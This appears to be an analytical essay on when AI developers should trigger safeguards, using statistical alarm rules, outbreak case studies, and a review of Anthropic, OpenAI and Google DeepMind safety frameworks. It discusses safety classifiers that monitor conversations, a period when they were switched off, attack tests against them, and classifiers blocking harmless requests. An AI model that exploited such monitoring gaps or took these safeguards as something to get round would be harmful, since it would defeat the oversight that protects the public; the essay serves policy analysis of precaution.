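A developer who counts incidents every quarter can decide after each count whether to act, dismiss the danger or keep watching. The sequential likelihood-ratio test does this for two specific hypotheses. Suppose the normal rate is one incident a quarter and the dangerous rate is four. A quarter with x incidents multiplies the likelihood ratio, the probability of the data under the dangerous rate divided by their probability under the normal rate, by

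4ˣ × e^(−3)

The developer can track a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed incidents if the danger is real divided by their probability if it is not. Each quarter multiplies this ratio by 0.05 if there are no incidents, 0.2 if there is one, 0.8 if there are two, 3.2 if there are three and 12.7 if there are four. If α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm and β the acceptable chance of missing the danger, the developer acts when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α and dismisses the danger when it falls to β/(1 − α). With α = 5% and β = 10%, these limits are 18 and 0.105. Four incidents in the first quarter and three in the second give a ratio of about 41, so the developer would act after two quarters.

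Those error rates are only conventions. *Using Bayes' Rule to Define the Value of Evidence from Syndromic Surveillance* suggests acting when the odds of an outbreak, given the evidence, pass a threshold that reflects the consequences of acting and not acting. It gives one to one and one to a hundred as possible thresholds for starting an investigation. In the worked case, the threshold is a probability of 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. If the developer's initial probability was 0.5%, or odds of 1 to 199, a likelihood ratio of about 4 is enough to reach it, compared with the conventional limit of 18. A single quarter with four incidents would justify safeguards, whereas under the conventional limit the developer would have to wait.

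The test assumes a constant rate, which is a serious weakness if danger can appear later. Suppose 1, 0, 2, 1, 4 and 3 incidents occur in six successive quarters. The ratio falls to 0.01 after the second quarter, so the developer dismisses the danger and stops watching before incidents increase.

A cumulative-sum chart avoids this by never letting good news build up. Its score after each quarter is

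new score = max(0, old score + incidents − 2)

The value 2 lies between the normal and dangerous rates and is rounded from 2.16, the value given by the likelihood ratio. Over the same six quarters, the score is 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 3, so an alarm set at 3 would sound in the sixth quarter.

Raising the alarm level makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. The table assumes a normal rate of one and a rise to four.

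| Alarm level | Average time between false alarms | The same for 20 kinds of incident | Average time to detect the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 years | 6 months | 5 months |
| 3 | 38 years | 1.9 years | 6 months |
| 5 | 480 years | 24 years | 9 months |

A developer watching 20 kinds of incident could reasonably choose level 3 if an alarm only starts an investigation, and level 5 if it stops a product. Level 5 takes three months longer, which is nearly one doubling at the pace used here.

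Neither method distinguishes a more dangerous system from better detection or heavier use, so the count has to be corrected for changes in detection and use, like any other rate. The normal rate is also an estimate, and if it is really two a quarter instead of one, the chart will often give false alarms.

### Where to put the trigger

A trigger is the measured value at which a developer starts to act. If safeguards take T months to prepare and the ability doubles every D months, the ability will grow by a factor of 2^(T/D) in the meantime. To have the safeguards ready when the ability reaches the threshold, the developer has to start at

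trigger = threshold × 2^(−T/D)

If preparation takes six months and the ability doubles every 3.6 months, it doubles 1.67 times during preparation, so the trigger is about 32% of the threshold. If the doubling time might be 2.5 months, the trigger has to allow for 2.4 doublings and falls to about 19% of the threshold.

T has to include the full delay before work begins. A model may cross the trigger just after a test, and the next test's result may take time to reach the people who decide.

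| What T includes | Doubling in 3.6 months | Doubling in 2.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months to build the safeguards | 32% | 19% |
| Also up to 3 months until the next test | 18% | 8% |
| Also 2 months until the result arrives | 12% | 5% |

A developer can raise the trigger by testing more often or preparing safeguards in advance, and either may require fewer resources than starting work at 5% of the threshold.

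An early trigger is also easier to measure. Suppose the threshold is a time horizon of 80 hours. METR trusts its task suite only up to 16 hours, but a trigger at 19% of the threshold would be about 15 hours, just within that range.

The choice of doubling time matters because the errors have different costs. If the developer sets the trigger at 32% and the ability then doubles every 2.5 months, the model reaches the threshold after 4.2 months and the safeguards are 1.8 months late. If the developer sets it at 19% and the doubling time is 3.6 months, the safeguards are ready 2.6 months early. Suppose each month too late costs 20 times as much as each month too early. The expected cost is lowest when the chance of being late is

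cost of a month early / (cost of a month early + cost of a month late) = 1/21

or about 5%. The developer should therefore plan for a doubling time so short that there is only a 5% chance of a shorter one. The central estimate would leave the safeguards late about half the time. With only six models, the short end of the interval is uncertain as well, so the trigger will always be partly a judgement.

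Very early triggers may go off for every new model and lose their meaning. A trigger at 5% of the threshold is 4.3 doublings below it, so with a doubling time of seven months, the threshold is still two and a half years away. A developer could reasonably start designing a safeguard that early, but would find it hard to defend halting a release for that long.

### Starting with measures that can be reversed

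By the same formula, measures that take longer have to start earlier, even if they are less drastic. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, work on a safeguard that takes a year has to start at 10% of the threshold. Work on one that takes six months can wait until 32%, and on one that takes a month, such as limiting access to vetted users, until 82%.

A developer needs less evidence to justify an action it can reverse. In the worked case, suppose the developer can recover 80% of the loss from acting if the danger turns out not to be real. A false alarm then means a loss of 0.2 units instead of 1, and the probability of danger needed to justify acting falls from 2% to 0.4%. If the developer can recover 95%, it falls to 0.1%. Acting reversibly can also have a lower expected loss than waiting. At a 5% probability of danger, the expected loss is 2.74 units for acting now and dismantling the safeguards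 after a clean test, compared with 3.08 for waiting a month for the same test.

A developer can take many such measures without knowing what is wrong. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a warning signal alone can trigger automatic limits and precautionary shutdowns. Some safeguards, such as running tests without internet access, don't need a signal. But the same paper notes that once the effects have spread to other systems, stopping the source may not undo the earlier damage. Failing to shut down may therefore cause others permanent harm, whereas the developer can reverse a shutdown.

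Thompson and colleagues similarly suggest that when authorities can't undo a control measure, it may be best to use a little at first and more later, once better estimates show that heavy measures are likely to help. Under this approach, temporary measures can become permanent because nobody has to justify keeping them. An expiry date, or a test result that ends the measure, reduces that risk.

The developer should write down the stages and their triggers before the data arrive. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) calls such if-then rules tripwires rather than forecasts, because they set out who will act and how without predicting when. They protect against panic, since a chart covering 20 kinds of incident already allows for the occasional bad quarter. They also protect against excuses for ignoring a trigger. Tests this noisy usually have some fault, and a developer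 whose model crosses a trigger shortly before its planned release has a strong reason to look for one.

A fixed number can still be a crude rule. Thompson and colleagues compared three simple triggers for vaccination: 15 days since the start of the outbreak, eight farms ever infected and seven farms currently infected. They set each number to the value that worked best on average. A method that re-estimated the spread every week and simulated the cost of waiting had a lower average cost than all three and led to fewer major epidemics. However, when outbreaks became expensive under this method, their costs tended to be near the top of the range.

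A developer can commit in advance and still adapt to new data by fixing the procedure and letting the trigger move as the estimated doubling time changes. The procedure would specify which data to use, how to do the calculation, and how to weigh the harms of acting too early or too late. Outsiders would find this harder to check than a single number, and a developer could tune the calculation until it gave a convenient answer. Publishing the procedure and requiring outside consent for changes would make such tuning harder. Without some such constraint, a company can abandon its own rule when following it becomes expensive.

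### Does exponential growth favour acting early?

*Let fever do its job*, a paper on the immune system, compares infections in the body with epidemics. In both, early measures have a disproportionate effect, yet their benefit is hard to see at the time and their cost looks excessive. For AI, the case for early action can be set out like this:

1. Harmful events, or the ability behind them, are growing exponentially.
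2. The harm grows along with them.
3. A measure taken now prevents more harm than the same measure taken later.
4. The extra harm from waiting is greater than the value of what people would learn.
5. So it is better to act now.

In an epidemic, the third premise follows from contagion. If cases double every three days and a control stops all further spread, introducing it six days later means four times as many cases. For AI, the premise is only partly true. One company's safeguards don't slow the growth of AI ability elsewhere, so starting early mainly ensures that the safeguards are ready in time. If incidents come from a shared cause, such as a misconfigured test, fixing it a month earlier prevents only a month's worth of incidents rather than a growing chain of later ones.

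The second premise can fail too. An ability that doubles from a very low level may do no harm until it nearly reaches the threshold, in which case acting before the trigger gains nothing. The fourth premise failed in Thompson and colleagues' simulations, where protection was expensive and most outbreaks died out. That premise is more likely to hold when safeguards are cheap, reversible or slow to build.

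The first premise fails when growth is an artefact of counting. In the earlier example of improving detection, the recorded number doubled from 100 to 200 while the true number stayed at 500 per half-year. Someone who extrapolates the records expects the harm to keep doubling, but each half-year of delay allows the same 500 incidents.

This removes the special urgency but not necessarily the reason to act, because 500 incidents is two and a half times the number in the latest record. If each incident does enough damage, the expected-loss rule justifies safeguards even without growth. People who discover that a trend is false should therefore recalculate the level before they relax.

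Developers often won't know whether the growth is real. An audit that applies the same review to random samples of old and new logs can help them find out. The waiting limits given earlier show whether there is time for one. In the worked case, with a 5% chance of danger and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the developer can finish a one-month audit before installing the safeguards. With a 20% chance, the limit is 12 days, so the developer should install the safeguards while the audit runs.

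## What happened when people acted early, late or wrongly

Three outbreaks left good records of what officials knew, expected and did, and what happened next. They test the decision rules harder than invented examples, where the author chooses how bad each outcome is. AI developers have made similar decisions since 2025, though it is too early to know how most of them turned out.

### Swine influenza, 1976

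In January 1976, influenza spread among army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. Laboratories found that two recruits had a strain resembling the supposed cause of the 1918 pandemic (Sencer and Millar, 2006, *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*). Blood tests then suggested that more than 200 soldiers had caught it. The base held about 19,000 people, a third of them recruits (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006, *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976*). In *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, the then director of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases recalls that the illness was reportedly mild, apart from one or two deaths.

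The evidence was a single cluster in crowded barracks, a setting where early data exaggerate how well a virus spreads. But a repeat of the 1918 pandemic was conceivable, and vaccine takes months to make. On 24 March, President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole population, and Congress provided $135 million. More than 40 million people received the vaccine between 1 October, when vaccination began, and 16 December, when it stopped, but no pandemic occurred.

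Some vaccinated people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is usually temporary but can kill. Sencer and Millar explain that because a few cases always occur in a large population, epidemiologists had to ask whether vaccinated people had more cases than expected, and whether closer surveillance could account for any excess. The consensus was that the excess seemed real. Later estimates put it at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 in all. About 30 of the vaccinated patients died.

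The expected-loss rule doesn't clearly show that the government overreacted. Suppose a pandemic would have killed 400 of every million Americans, roughly as in 1957, and the vaccine prevented 70% of those deaths. Vaccinating a million people would then save 280 lives in a pandemic and cause about 0.7 deaths whether or not one came. Counting only deaths, vaccination was worthwhile if the chance of a pandemic was above one in 400.

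The government could also have made the vaccine and stored it until the virus appeared elsewhere. If stockpiling preserved half the benefit, vaccinating at once was worthwhile only at a probability above one in 200. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne, who advised Ford, still defends immediate vaccination over stockpiling in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. Speed is an argument for his view, since vaccinating 43 million people took 11 weeks and influenza can cross a country faster than that.

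In *The Swine Flu Affair*, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) criticize how officials made decisions more than their worry about a pandemic. In March, officials decided both to make the vaccine and to give it to people, though the second decision could have waited, and they didn't prepare to reconsider. The southern hemisphere's winter then passed without the virus, which should have lowered anyone's estimate of the chance of a pandemic. Someone who started at 10%, and thought such a quiet winter was five times less likely if a pandemic was coming, should have dropped to about 2%.

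Congress's auditors later recommended that any programme based on very limited data be formally re-evaluated at fixed points. Sencer replied that officials had in effect done this in 1976, though not formally, and Neustadt and Fineberg concede that his reply has some merit. But officials did not state, for any of the reviews, a result that would have stopped the programme. In February 1977 the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, had to decide anew whether to release the withheld vaccine, as he recalls in his introduction to Neustadt and Fineberg.

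### Ebola, 2014

In September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) projected up to 1.4 million Ebola cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015. Its modellers used data up to late August and assumed no further intervention and no change in people's behaviour. They projected 550,000 reported cases, then multiplied by 2.5 to allow for unreported ones. They got the 2.5 by comparing the number of hospital beds their model predicted would be in use on one August day with the number actually in use. The figure was reasonable at the time, because the World Health Organization thought there were two to four times as many cases as the official count, according to *What Factors Might Have Led to the Emergence of Ebola*.

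Most of the projected 1.4 million cases came from compounding. The projection rose from 21,000 cases at the end of September to 1.4 million in 112 days, which is six doublings of 18 to 19 days each. With a doubling time of 30 days, the same starting number would have grown to about 280,000. By the target date, the two countries had reported about 19,000 cases, one twenty-ninth of the 550,000 projected.

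Other forecasters made similar errors. Althaus (2014), in *Estimating the Reproduction Number of Ebola Virus (EBOV) During the 2014 Outbreak*, found no sign by the end of August that transmission in Liberia was slowing, and estimated that each patient there infected 1.59 others, with an interval from 1.57 to 1.60. *Understanding Ebola* lists two other estimates for the country, 1.36 and 1.83, so the interval was far too narrow to cover the disagreement between models. *Ebola Cases and Health System Demand in Liberia* used data up to 2 September to forecast a median of 130,862 cases by the end of the year, with half of its simulations falling between 44,560 and 396,706. Liberia reported about 8,000. Multiplying that by 2.5 still gives less than half of 44,560.

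The CDC's model also had a hopeful scenario, which got less attention. If 70% of patients were in treatment units or effectively isolated by late December, the epidemic would be almost over by late January. Each month's delay in starting this effort would roughly triple the peak number of daily cases. The CDC therefore meant the 1.4 million figure as a warning about inaction and did not expect it to come true if governments responded.

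Governments responded, but probably too late to explain most of the shortfall in Liberia. The country's highest weekly count of confirmed cases was 364, in the first week of September, according to *Evaluating Subcriticality during the Ebola Epidemic in West Africa*. The CDC published its projection more than two weeks later. President Obama announced a military mission on 16 September, and the first treatment unit built by American troops opened in November. The New York Times later reported that the 11 units those troops built had treated 28 Ebola patients in total, and that nine had treated none.

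Treatment centres that were already open, safer burials and frightened people's own precautions are more likely explanations for the epidemic's decline in Liberia. When the decline began is not quite settled, because *Modeling the 2014 Ebola Virus Epidemic* estimates that each patient infected more than 2.3 others until mid-October, and overwhelmed laboratories could have hidden a later peak. But Nyenswah, Westercamp and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence for Declining Numbers of Ebola Cases*, also found a decline by October in the county around the capital, using treatment-unit admissions as well as laboratory tests. In Sierra Leone, confirmed cases did not peak until the last week of November, so the foreign response may have done much more there.

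None of this was clear in September, because the newest counts were the least complete. As late as 20 November, *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase* (Chowell, Simonsen and colleagues, 2014) reported that different models gave different answers about whether Liberia's epidemic was slowing. Sending help in September was right given the information available. Finishing empty treatment units months later repeated the 1976 error of not deciding in advance what evidence would change the plan.

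### A week in March 2020

Britain's government advised people to avoid unnecessary contact on 16 March 2020 and imposed a lockdown on 23 March. In the middle of that month, its scientific advisers were still assuming that the epidemic doubled every five to six days, when it was actually doubling about every three. Over one week, the advisers' figure implies growth by a factor of about 2.4, while the growth rate researchers later estimated, 0.24 a day, implies a factor of 5.4. Britain had also stopped testing most people outside hospitals on 12 March, which changed the share of cases recorded just when officials most needed consistent data.

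In November 2025 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, citing modelling, concluded that a lockdown on 16 March 2020 would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July, or 48% of the deaths in that period. Researchers at Columbia University estimated that acting a week earlier in the United States would have prevented about 36,000 deaths by early May, somewhat more than half of the total.

These estimates are lower than simple exponential growth would give. If infections had risen 5.4-fold in the last week before the British lockdown, acting a week earlier would have prevented about 81% of the deaths. A 48% reduction would follow if infections had been doubling about every seven days that week. People had begun to stay at home before the law required it, and the estimated effect of delay depends heavily on how much a model assumes this had already slowed the spread.

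Locking down sooner would probably have caused little extra disruption, because a lockdown that starts with fewer infections can also end sooner. That makes March 2020 the clearest of the three cases. The evidence of rapid growth was fairly good, the harm grew with the delay, and officials learned too little from waiting a week to justify it.

### When success removes the evidence

A correct warning can look like a false alarm if people act on it and prevent the harm. Suppose a developer gets ten warnings, each with a 20% chance of being right, and responds to all of them with safeguards that prevent the harm nine times out of ten. On average, two warnings will be right, but only 0.2 will be followed by visible harm. Someone who counts only visible harm will put the false-alarm rate at 98%, when it is really 80%.

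The Ebola case shows that the opposite mistake is just as easy, because an outcome far below the forecast can mean either that the forecast was bad or that the intervention worked. People who had called for a large response could credit it with the gap between 1.4 million and 19,000 cases, although Liberia's epidemic had probably begun to decline before most of the help arrived.

Comparing places that acted at different times, or checking whether the decline began before or after the measure, can distinguish a measure that worked from a forecast that was too high. It also helps if the forecaster publishes one forecast with the measure and one without it, as the CDC did. AI developers, unlike health authorities, can also run the same model with and without its safeguards.

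That works for tests, but it can't show what people would have done with a model. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*). Nobody can observe what those scientists would have achieved if Anthropic had not blocked them.

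### Two precautionary classifications

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which requires stricter protections against theft and misuse. These protections were required for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not determined that Opus 4 had this ability, but could not rule it out. The model did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried before.

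Anthropic had begun preparing after its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, showed some improvement but remained below the threshold. It wanted the protections ready before they were needed, and expected the first version to need fixing. Starting this early is close to what the trigger formula recommends. The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, AI models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of material, at first only on biological weapons. Anthropic expected moderate extra computing costs and some wrongly blocked requests, and kept the option of removing the protections if further tests showed that the new model didn't need them. It released the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time without these protections.

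"Could not rule out" could mean a 2% chance or a 50% chance. Anthropic didn't have to know which, because even a low probability was enough to justify a measure that had such small drawbacks and could be reversed.

OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer for the user. It treated the model as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level and was acting as a precaution. In February, OpenAI had already described its models as on the cusp of this ability, so it had about five months to prepare.

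It is still unclear whether either classification was a false alarm. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which used models from mid-2025, found no significant benefit to novices, but its results were also consistent with a doubling of their success. By September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 stated that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon. If Opus 4 was not dangerous, Anthropic took the precaution at most 16 months early and could use that time to test and improve the precaution.

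Triggering a safeguard on time doesn't help where it isn't running, and these protections also had a large gap. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons classifiers had been switched off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). The gap was probably less dangerous than its size suggests, because contractors are fewer and easier to identify than the public.

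### Triggers, margins and unclear results

The three leading Western developers have published frameworks that link dangerous capabilities to safeguards. The table covers OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 and Anthropic's policy of July 2026, which was still in force on 2 December.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
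|---|---|---|---|
| What calls for stronger safeguards | Capability thresholds described in words | "High" and "Critical" capability levels | "Critical capability levels" |
| Earlier warning | None fixed | Test scores, chosen in advance, that suggest a level may have been reached | Alert thresholds meant to go off before a model can reach the level between tests |
| Margin or lead time as a number | None | None | None |
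| False-alarm rate | None | None | None |
| Who settles unclear results | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal review bodies |

Google DeepMind's alert thresholds come closest to the triggers derived earlier, because they allow for the interval between tests. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity. The company judged that the model had not reached the critical level, but began preparing safeguards. Outsiders can't check whether such a threshold is early enough without knowing how fast the company expects the capability to grow and how long its safeguards take to build.

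Anthropic no longer has a numerical margin, but its first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which combines training compute with gains in efficiency. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) illustrates normal progress with a ninefold increase in effective compute a year. At that pace, a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months. Version 3.4's example of a dramatic acceleration is two years of progress in one, an 81-fold increase, which would use up the buffer in about five months.

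Anthropic dropped the buffer in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was not mature enough for it to predict how large the buffer should be. It also admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. But uncertainty about the buffer's size doesn't justify dropping it. A developer that doesn't know how much margin it needs should choose a larger one, for the same reason that it should plan for a short doubling time.

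The current policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months. If abilities double every 3.6 months, safeguards take six months to build, and a developer could learn of the need only from a report six months away, the trigger would have to be at 10% of the threshold. Anthropic has also promised a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, which would raise the figure to about 26%. However, the policy does not limit how long Anthropic may take to make that determination.

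Outsiders can calculate how often a warning will go off if it follows an explicit rule, but not if its threshold is described in words. One of Anthropic's early warning tests for autonomy, which *anthropic rewrote its rsp* reproduces, had five tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and the warning went off if it passed at least half the tasks. If the tasks are equally hard and the attempts independent, a model that succeeds in 2% of attempts has a 5% chance of setting off the warning, one that succeeds in 7% has about an even chance, and one that succeeds in 15% has a 94% chance.

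The frameworks' own false-alarm rate can't yet be estimated from experience. Even if both precautionary classifications of 2025 prove right, two cases without a false alarm are compatible with a rate of up to 78%.

*Responsible Scaling*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes numerical limits on yearly risk. It tentatively sets the threshold for each safety level a hundred times lower than the next. Current estimates of risk are too rough even for gaps that wide. Righetti's 90% interval for the yearly chance of an AI-assisted epidemic ran from 0.15% to 13%, a factor of nearly 90, so a single estimate could cover almost the whole gap between two levels.

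A developer's rule for handling unclear results can delay its response by more than seven months. Suppose a measurement of an ability could be off by a factor of two in either direction. A developer that acts once it can't rule out that the ability has crossed the threshold will act when the measurement reaches half the threshold. One that waits until it is confident of the crossing will act when the measurement reaches twice the threshold. That is two doublings later, or 7.2 months at 3.6 months per doubling.

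From October 2024, Anthropic's older policy favoured acting because it required an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold. Under the current policy, the threshold for automated research is met if Anthropic "determine[s]" that it is. Anthropic says in the current policy that it can't yet specify in great detail, in advance, which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

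### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the higher biology threshold

Anthropic's higher biology threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to making such weapons. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was still below the threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance, and asked what higher number would have counted as crossing the threshold.

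The doubt is justified, because the results of the biology exercise described earlier conflicted and Anthropic has published no rule for combining them. Taken alone, the working time the model saved experts would suggest rapid progress towards the threshold, while the feasibility of the plans would suggest that the model is still far from it.

Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. An ability that doubles every 3.6 months grows by a factor of about 1.6 in those ten weeks, so a trigger set at half the threshold would normally go off at least one release early. The trigger would fail if a new training method made the next model four times as capable. Testing unfinished models during training would help catch such a jump. The precursors described earlier would also help, but only for abilities where somebody has found them.

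Anthropic has also become more willing to accept uncertainty. In May 2025 it added safeguards because it could not rule out that a model had reached the lower threshold. In September 2026 it judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2, but it released Claude Fable 5.1, the public version of the same model, with the same biological safeguards as before.

Those safeguards already covered much of biology, and crossing CB-2 would commit Anthropic mainly to extending protections of the same strength to more kinds of use, so this is less of a reversal than it looks. But the extension would be a fairly small burden, so even a modest probability of a crossing could justify it under the expected-loss rule.

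### Do thresholds move when models reach them?

Critics argue that developers revise their rules whenever the rules begin to bind. Anthropic's record contains several changes that fit this description.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the next safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. *anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that the company had not publicly done so when it released Opus 4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. According to the changelog in the current policy, the decision to drop the promise came in March 2025, two months before the release. The summary of the March 2025 revision on Anthropic's website mentions only the commitment that replaced the promise.

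On 14 May 2025, eight days before the release, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people getting around the safeguards, not from a few employees stealing the model. That may well be true, but the argument is less convincing so close to the release than it would have been a year earlier.

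The largest change came in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The third version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer commits to following those recommendations if other developers don't. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. Pausing and continuing could both end in catastrophe, so the precautionary principle doesn't settle which to choose. But any developer can make the same argument at any time, and if they all act on it, none of them will pause.

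Anthropic has since changed its threshold for automated research twice. In April, it specified that a doubling meant doubling the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity. In July, it specified that a steady pace would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. By November, METR's central estimate of the acceleration was close to a doubling. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's judgements on biology and, tentatively, on misalignment, but objected to its decision that the automated research threshold had not been crossed.

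Anthropic's explanation for the July change is reasonable. The threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace gives less reason to expect that. The revision also came four months before METR's report, so it was not a reaction to that result, though Anthropic could see its own progress all along. How Anthropic treats an uncertain estimate matters more now. METR's interval extended roughly a factor of 1.5 either side of its central figure. A company that acts when it can't rule out a doubling would have acted once the estimate reached about 1.3, while one that wants to be confident of a doubling would wait until about 3. Anthropic doesn't specify in its policy which rule applies, so it is unclear whether an estimate near 2 counts as a crossing.

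Some revision is unavoidable, since nobody in 2023 could have written good thresholds for the models of 2026. The objection applies most strongly to how Anthropic makes the changes. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose them, and they also normally decide whether the company's risk assessments are adequate. The board must approve changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest. Outside review of a Risk Report is compulsory only if the trust asks for it, or if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model past the research threshold. So if Anthropic decides that a model hasn't crossed that threshold, it also avoids one of the duties that would let outsiders check the decision.

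### What precaution costs

Other critics think developers already do too much on too little evidence. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it tuned the safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model quickly. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the safeguards intervened in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. Suppose the true figure was 4%, and one session in 100,000 involved a real attempt at serious misuse. Even if the safeguards caught every such attempt, 3,999 of every 4,000 interventions would be false alarms.

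*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August but continued to bar dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic was therefore willing, on reflection, to answer most of the requests it had been blocking. The episode supports the critics' claims about the drawbacks of the blocks, but it also shows that Anthropic, unlike officials in 1976, started strictly and loosened a reversible measure after two months of data.

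Anthropic releases one model with two levels of safeguards, so part of the performance lost to safeguards can be measured. paddo (2026) notes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to security. The benefit is partly measurable too. The safeguards didn't stop every attack, but they kept attackers away from the strongest model. When they intervene, they pass the request to a weaker model, and every successful attack in Anthropic's own attack tests ran on that weaker model.

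For biology, the comparison depends on how many lives are lost when safeguards block medical research, which no one has estimated. In Righetti's model, an AI system that passed both of its tests would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year. If safeguards prevented half of them, they would be worthwhile unless they held back medical research enough to cause 6,000 deaths a year. Giving vetted researchers access reduces that harm, and with the November release Anthropic invited biomedical research organisations to apply for Mythos 5.2. Because the deaths from blocked research haven't been estimated and the 12,000 comes from very uncertain inputs, people who weigh the same evidence can disagree about whether the safeguards are too strict.
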